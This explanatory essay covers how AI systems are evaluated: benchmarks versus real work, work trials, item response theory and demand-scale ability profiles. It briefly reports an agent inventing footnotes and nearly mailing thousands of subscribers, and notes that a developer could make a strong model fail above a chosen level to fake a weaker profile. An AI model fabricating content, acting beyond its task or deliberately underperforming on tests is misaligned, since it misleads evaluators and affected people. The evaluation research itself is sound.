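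Whoever writes up a medical case has already done part of the doctor's work by choosing the relevant symptoms and putting them in order. A patient has to decide what to mention, may leave out the detail that matters, and then has to judge the reply. Medical exams for people don't test how well a candidate questions patients either, but that does little harm, because nobody becomes a doctor without spending years learning to do it. A model that passes the same exam has not had that training, so anyone who wants to offer it to patients needs to test it with patients.

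Programmers are more practised users of AI than patients are, but the same gap has appeared in their work. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR ran an experiment in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and more recent evidence mostly shows large gains, at least in the amount of code produced.

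### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share and manage code. The study combined public activity from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. To estimate a tool's effect, it compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

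The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a set of related changes that a programmer saves together, and a pull request is a request for the project to accept changes.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
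| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues think that people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the changes, decide what belongs in the next version and prepare it for users.

They describe each stage of the work with a formula from economics that combines what arrives from the stage before, A, with the human effort at this stage, H. Its main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one of the two can replace the other. At zero, neither can make up for a shortage of the other at all. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If A and H also have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), the output Y of a stage is

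Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, the output is 1. If AI doubles A and human effort (H) stays the same, the output rises to 1.21. If AI multiplies A by ten, the output rises to 1.26, and more code cannot raise it further. Software passes through several such stages, and some of the gain is lost at each.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, and some might have done so just before a busy period, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and by checking that the same method finds no such effect for tools without AI. Counting releases can also understate progress, because a release with ten improvements counts the same as one with two. But the researchers found a similar pattern among users. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025,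 most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, while total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces they studied.

The coding benchmarks may still measure coding accurately. But a model could write excellent code every time and still add little to what a company ships, just as a brilliant new programmer would on a team where changes wait weeks for review. A benchmark score is evidence about one task, and how much more the whole job produces also depends on the other tasks and who does them. This is why Demirer, in an MIT Sloan article, advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time.

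### Work trials

Some employers have stopped using tests to predict performance and try candidates out instead. In *WAC* (2026), Benn Stancil describes how the software company Linear pays candidates to spend two to five days on a real project with its team and internal tools. Stancil argues that a test can't reproduce a job, because so much depends on a company's own tools, habits and colleagues, and that the same is now true for AI agents that use those tools.

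In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher gave early 2026 AI agents three tasks from his own work. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data, but after two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments in total, the researcher thought it would be easier to start again. The third task, copying a finished article from one website to another, was tedious but needed no expertise. One agent couldn't reliably copy the text. Another copied the text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

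Models have improved greatly since then, so these failures are out of date, but the trial still revealed problems that GDPval, the best realistic benchmark of the time, had missed. OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write GDPval's tasks, which take an expert four to seven hours. Other experts graded the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. GPT-5.2 had already matched the professionals on these tasks. But GDPval's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are clearly defined and come with what the model needs, and none require moving footnotes between two hard-to-use websites.

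Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, recommends a similar approach in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*. He says a company should give several models realistic samples of its own work, run each sample more than once, and have its experts grade the results. He also suggests testing judgement, and did so by asking a number of models to rate a deliberately dubious idea for a drone guacamole delivery business from 1 to 10. He would have given it 2 at most. Each model gave much the same answer in all ten attempts, but some models rated the idea three or four points higher than others.

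Asking a model about guacamole drones ten times shows only that its opinion of that one idea is stable. To learn whether the model is too generous in general, a company would need to test it on many proposals, including some good ones, and preferably old ones whose outcomes the company already knows.

Trials of actual work also need enough tasks to show which model is better. Suppose one model can do 90% of a company's tasks and another can do 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the better model will win a 20-task trial only about 75% of the time. They will tie 12% of the time, and the worse model will win the other 13%. With 100 tasks, the better model wins about 97% of the time. Few employers could put a human candidate through 100 tasks, but a model can do them overnight, though someone needs time to grade the results.

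The makers of Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, publish results from a trial of this sort. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on 21 Rails tasks, while Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57. A difference of one run means nothing, so someone who builds websites with Rails would choose among the three mainly on price. The runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5.

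Stancil would include a cheap alternative in every trial for comparison. Baseball analysts rate a player by how many more games the team wins with him than with a replacement any club could easily get. A company could likewise measure how much better a specialised AI product performs than an ordinary agent, such as Claude Code, connected to the company's own documents. Getting 85% of the tasks right is much less impressive if the ordinary agent gets 84%.

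A trial of a model also goes out of date faster than a trial of a person. Stancil cites a count of 62 new models in 126 days, and a new version may be better at one part of the work and worse at another. Companies that keep their trial tasks private can run them again on each new version, but they will need to replace the tasks that every model passes.

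## Predicting new tasks from the demands of each question

A company that tries several models on its own work learns which one does that work best, but learns little about how they would do on other tasks. To predict how a model will do on a new task, the company would need to know which abilities the task requires and whether the model has them. Psychologists have long made such predictions for exam questions, and some researchers now apply a version of their method to AI.

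### Ability and difficulty on one scale

*Item response theory* places test takers and questions on the same scale. It gives the chance that someone answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the question separates people with ability above b from people with ability below it. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If b = 0 and a = 1.5, a person with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance and a person with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance. If a = 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of high ability.

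An examiner who knows a and b for every question can compare people who took different tests and forecast how someone will do on a question that only other people have tried.

Both uses require values of b estimated from test takers who find the same things hard. Suppose an examiner estimates b from people and gets −2 for counting the letters in a word and 2 for solving an integral, with a = 1.5 for both. An average person, with θ = 0, has a 95% chance of getting the first right and a 5% chance of getting the second right. A hypothetical language model takes a test with equal numbers of each and gets 40% of the letter questions and 90% of the integrals right, for a total score of 65%.

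An ability of about 1.45 fits this total best. At that ability, the formula predicts 99% on the letter questions and 31% on the integrals, so the total is right but both parts are badly wrong. No other value of θ would help, because when a is the same, the formula always predicts a higher chance of success on the question with the lower b. The test lacks measurement invariance, since it relates to ability differently in people and in the model.

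The examiner could instead estimate b from the answers of language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out two problems with this. The estimates depend on which models took part, and the mix of models changes every few months. Also, b can't be estimated for a new question until enough models have answered it, which is too late for someone who wants a forecast beforehand.

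The linear logistic test model, an extension from 1973, calculates a question's difficulty from a list of the question's demands, so it can estimate the difficulty of new questions. But it still gives each test taker a single ability score, which can't describe an AI system that is good at integrals and bad at questions about letters.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues replaced the single difficulty value with 18 separate ratings, each from 0 (no demand) to 5 (level 5 or above).

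| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking | Attention and search; understanding text; expressing ideas; forming new concepts; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared before); volume (how long it takes) |

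A story in which Sally looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten easy sums marked as one question would get a higher rating for volume than a single easy sum, but the same rating for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

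The researchers tried to tie each level to how many people could meet the demand. At level 3, at least 95% of random groups of 1,000 people should include someone who can answer, but fewer than 95% of groups of 100 should. This means between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer. (The paper defines the level as the highest number that passes this check, but the researchers must mean the lowest, because a larger group always passes more easily.) For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to the stages from elementary school to graduate school. These figures are a rule of thumb, since the researchers did not test large samples of people on the questions.

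The levels again depend on what people find hard, which may bring back the original problem. The scales measure different kinds of difficulty separately, so a model can be strong in mathematics and weak at understanding other minds. But the method still assumes that, within each scale, tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models.

GPT-4o rated the questions. For each scale, it received a question and a written description of every level with three examples, and reasoned step by step before giving a number. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

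Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions. Three of them rated each question on a single scale, and they settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. Outsiders might have agreed less, since the authors presumably knew better what the descriptions were supposed to mean.

### When a test measures more than its label

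Before any model is tested on a benchmark, the ratings can show whether it measures what its makers say it does. Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults. A benchmark lacks *specificity* if its questions also make heavy demands on other abilities, and lacks *sensitivity* if they cover only a narrow range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure.

One set of questions from a civil service exam is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but the questions are also rated as demanding on almost every other scale, except spatial reasoning and expressing ideas. A model could fail them because it lacked some knowledge or missed the relevant information, so a low score would not show that it was bad at logic. The questions in TimeDial and TimeQA, two tests of reasoning about time, all make similar demands on that kind of reasoning, so they can't show at what level a model starts to fail.

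Some mixing of demands is unavoidable, because a written logic test also requires reading comprehension. The researchers found very few questions that made only one kind of demand. Mixing does the most harm when the extra demand is higher than the one the test is labeled as measuring.

The golf-ball question would probably get moderate ratings for quantitative and spatial reasoning and a low rating for atypicality, because it has been discussed so often. Those ratings would give little support to an interviewer's claim that it tests creativity.

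### Building a model's ability profile

To build a model's profile, Zhou and colleagues ran it on all 16,108 questions. For each scale, they kept only the questions that had no higher demand on any other scale, calculated the share of right answers at each level and fitted a curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve falls to 50%.

On natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the selected questions right, and its ability was estimated at 4.3. If the researchers added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models do, unlike the general factor that researchers find by comparing many models.

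The profiles of 15 models showed that larger ones mostly had more knowledge. Models that reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The finding about understanding other minds is less certain because only about 300 questions placed a meaningful demand on that ability.

The top of the scale is also uncertain. Few questions were at level 5, and the best models still got a good share of those right. To estimate abilities above 5, the researchers had to extend the curve beyond the data, and they assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20. A different assumption would have somewhat changed the estimates for the strongest models.

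### Forecasting answers to new questions

A tester can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly by comparing the model's profile with the question's demands. In the paper's simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. Unlike a percentage score, the comparison also shows why the model would fail.

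For their main forecasts, the researchers used a random forest, a more flexible method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each model to predict from a question's 19 numbers whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared these forests with a random forest that used the average of numerical representations of the question's words, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

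The table gives the probability that a method predicts a higher chance of success on a question the model gets right than on one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions in the forecast | Demand ratings | Average of the words | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
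| Tasks left out of the training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings were no better than the trained Llama model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar ones. Their predicted probabilities of success were also more accurate on new benchmarks, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

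The method works less well for the stronger models than the averages suggest. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but the score for o1, which reasons step by step, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which is plausible because o1 got 84% of all the questions right, leaving few failures to learn from. The demand levels may also be a less accurate measure of what is hard for reasoning models. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and testing the method on today's models would require much harder questions.

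Even the new benchmarks consisted of written questions with one correct answer. The researchers had excluded tasks that require long answers or allow several good ones. They also dropped more than a quarter of the questions they had collected, mostly because a language model flagged them as faulty or because two automatic graders scored an answer differently. Cleaning the data like this makes sense for a first study, but unclear instructions and disputed results are common at work, so a method that forecasts performance on exam questions may not forecast how well a system repairs software.

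### How much the separate scales add

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the study in *Nature* under the same title. Its supplement includes several tests of whether the method needs so many scales. The next table uses the same measure as the previous one.

| What the forecast uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
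| The 16 scales for thinking and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A question's unusualness, length and guessability predict quite a lot by themselves, although none is an ability that benchmark makers usually want to measure. The other 16 scales predict almost as well without them, partly because the two groups overlap. Questions that need advanced knowledge also tend to be longer and more unusual.

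The last row shows the results of using a single rating, GPT-4o's estimate of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. The full set of numbers beat this rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks, but by only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. For the two largest DeepSeek models in the study, the single rating did slightly better. Much of the method's success on new benchmarks may therefore come from GPT-4o's general ability to judge difficulty.

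The profile did less well when the researchers used it directly, in a formula that compares a model's abilities with a question's demands and needs no further training. At its best setting, the formula scored 0.76 on the questions that had produced the profile, compared with 0.84 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Most of the evidence for accurate forecasts therefore comes from combining the ratings with a trained predictor, and it gives weaker support to the idea that a model's 18 abilities are enough to forecast its answers.

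The 18 separate scales are still useful because, when a model is predicted to fail, they suggest whether to give it reference material, choose a model that reasons better or divide the task into shorter pieces. A buyer can't tell this from a single rating.

*Scales++* (2025) instead uses the scales to choose small sets of questions that can replace a full benchmark. This would save computing costs, but it is different from forecasting individual answers on new kinds of work.

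### Demands that nobody listed

People chose the 18 scales, drawing on research into human psychology, animals and AI, so a forecast can miss any difficulty they didn't think of. For example, leading models of 2024 often failed to count the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word in chunks that hid its letters. No scale measures how well a model can identify the letters in a chunk, so the task would probably get a low rating on every scale and the method would wrongly predict success.

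The random forest can partly make up for a missing scale if the difficulty it would have measured tends to occur alongside one that is measured. But the two may not occur together in a new kind of task, and the tester would have no warning. The first version of the scales also covers only text, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of reading a picture correctly. Misread pictures accounted for most of the wrong answers to the easy questions in Google's *Humanity's First Exam*. The researchers expect to add scales, and a repeated failure that the existing ones can't explain would be a good reason to do so.

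Relying on a language model for the ratings seems to be a smaller problem. The forecasts were almost as good when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater, and using a small Llama model lowered the score on new benchmarks only from 0.75 to 0.71. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict from DeepSeek's ratings as well as from its own, so its predictability doesn't seem to depend on its having rated the questions itself. Different language models may still make the same rating errors, since they learn from similar text.

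Zhou and colleagues note that a dishonest developer could also use the scales' descriptions to make a strong model fail every question above a chosen level, which would produce a believable profile of a weaker model.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A successful forecast shows that a score is useful, but it doesn't establish what the score means. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that testers should validate the conclusions they draw from a score rather than the test itself, a view that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies to automatic measures of text quality. A model's score on golf-ball questions, for example, might be good evidence that it can estimate volumes but poor evidence that it can plan with incomplete information.

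*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) bases its approach to AI testing on the idea that the evidence has to match the claim. A high score on a mathematics benchmark may support the claim that a model can solve mathematics test problems, but the broader claim that it can reason needs further evidence, such as results on reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

To match evidence to a claim, a tester must first define the claim. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels that AI researchers often conflate. In the golf-ball case, the background concept could be "reasoning with incomplete information". A more systematic version might define this as choosing sensible assumptions, combining them correctly and recognising which one matters most. The measurement instrument is the question with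 its scoring rule, and the measurement is the score one answer gets. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument, skipping the systematic definition. An interviewer who likes a puzzle and decides afterwards that it tests "creativity" skips it too.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found common weaknesses in how researchers define what they want to measure, choose tasks and score the answers. These weaken the claims based on the results. A task that poorly represents the ability it is supposed to test can mislead governments as well as researchers, so the review includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

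A team could follow a checklist, defining its concept carefully and justifying every task, and still produce a score that predicts nothing outside the test. A test can also be predictive without being well understood. Job interviews predict job performance, although psychologists are unsure what the interviews measure.

The table shows what each approach would require before golf-ball puzzle scores could support a claim that a model will plan a company's deliveries well.

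| Approach | What the tester would need |
|---|---|
| Item response theory | Difficulties for the puzzles and the delivery tasks, estimated from similar models, and evidence that one ability explains success on both |
| Demand scales | Ratings of both kinds of task, a profile based on many questions, and accurate forecasts for delivery tasks left out of the training |
| Salaudeen and colleagues | A precise claim about deliveries and evidence for each step that leads to it from the puzzle scores |
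| Wallach and colleagues | A definition of good planning that is specific enough to show which parts of it the puzzles test |
| *Measuring what Matters* | A clear definition of the ability, and reasons to think that the puzzles represent it and that the scoring captures it |

Most companies could run the forecasting test on a small scale. The tester would take 100 old delivery problems, write down the chance that the model will solve each one, and then run the model. The forecasts should beat both the model's average success rate on earlier deliveries and a simple rating of how hard each problem looks. The tester should also make a second set of forecasts without the puzzle scores. If the second set is just as accurate, the company has no reason to keep using the puzzles.
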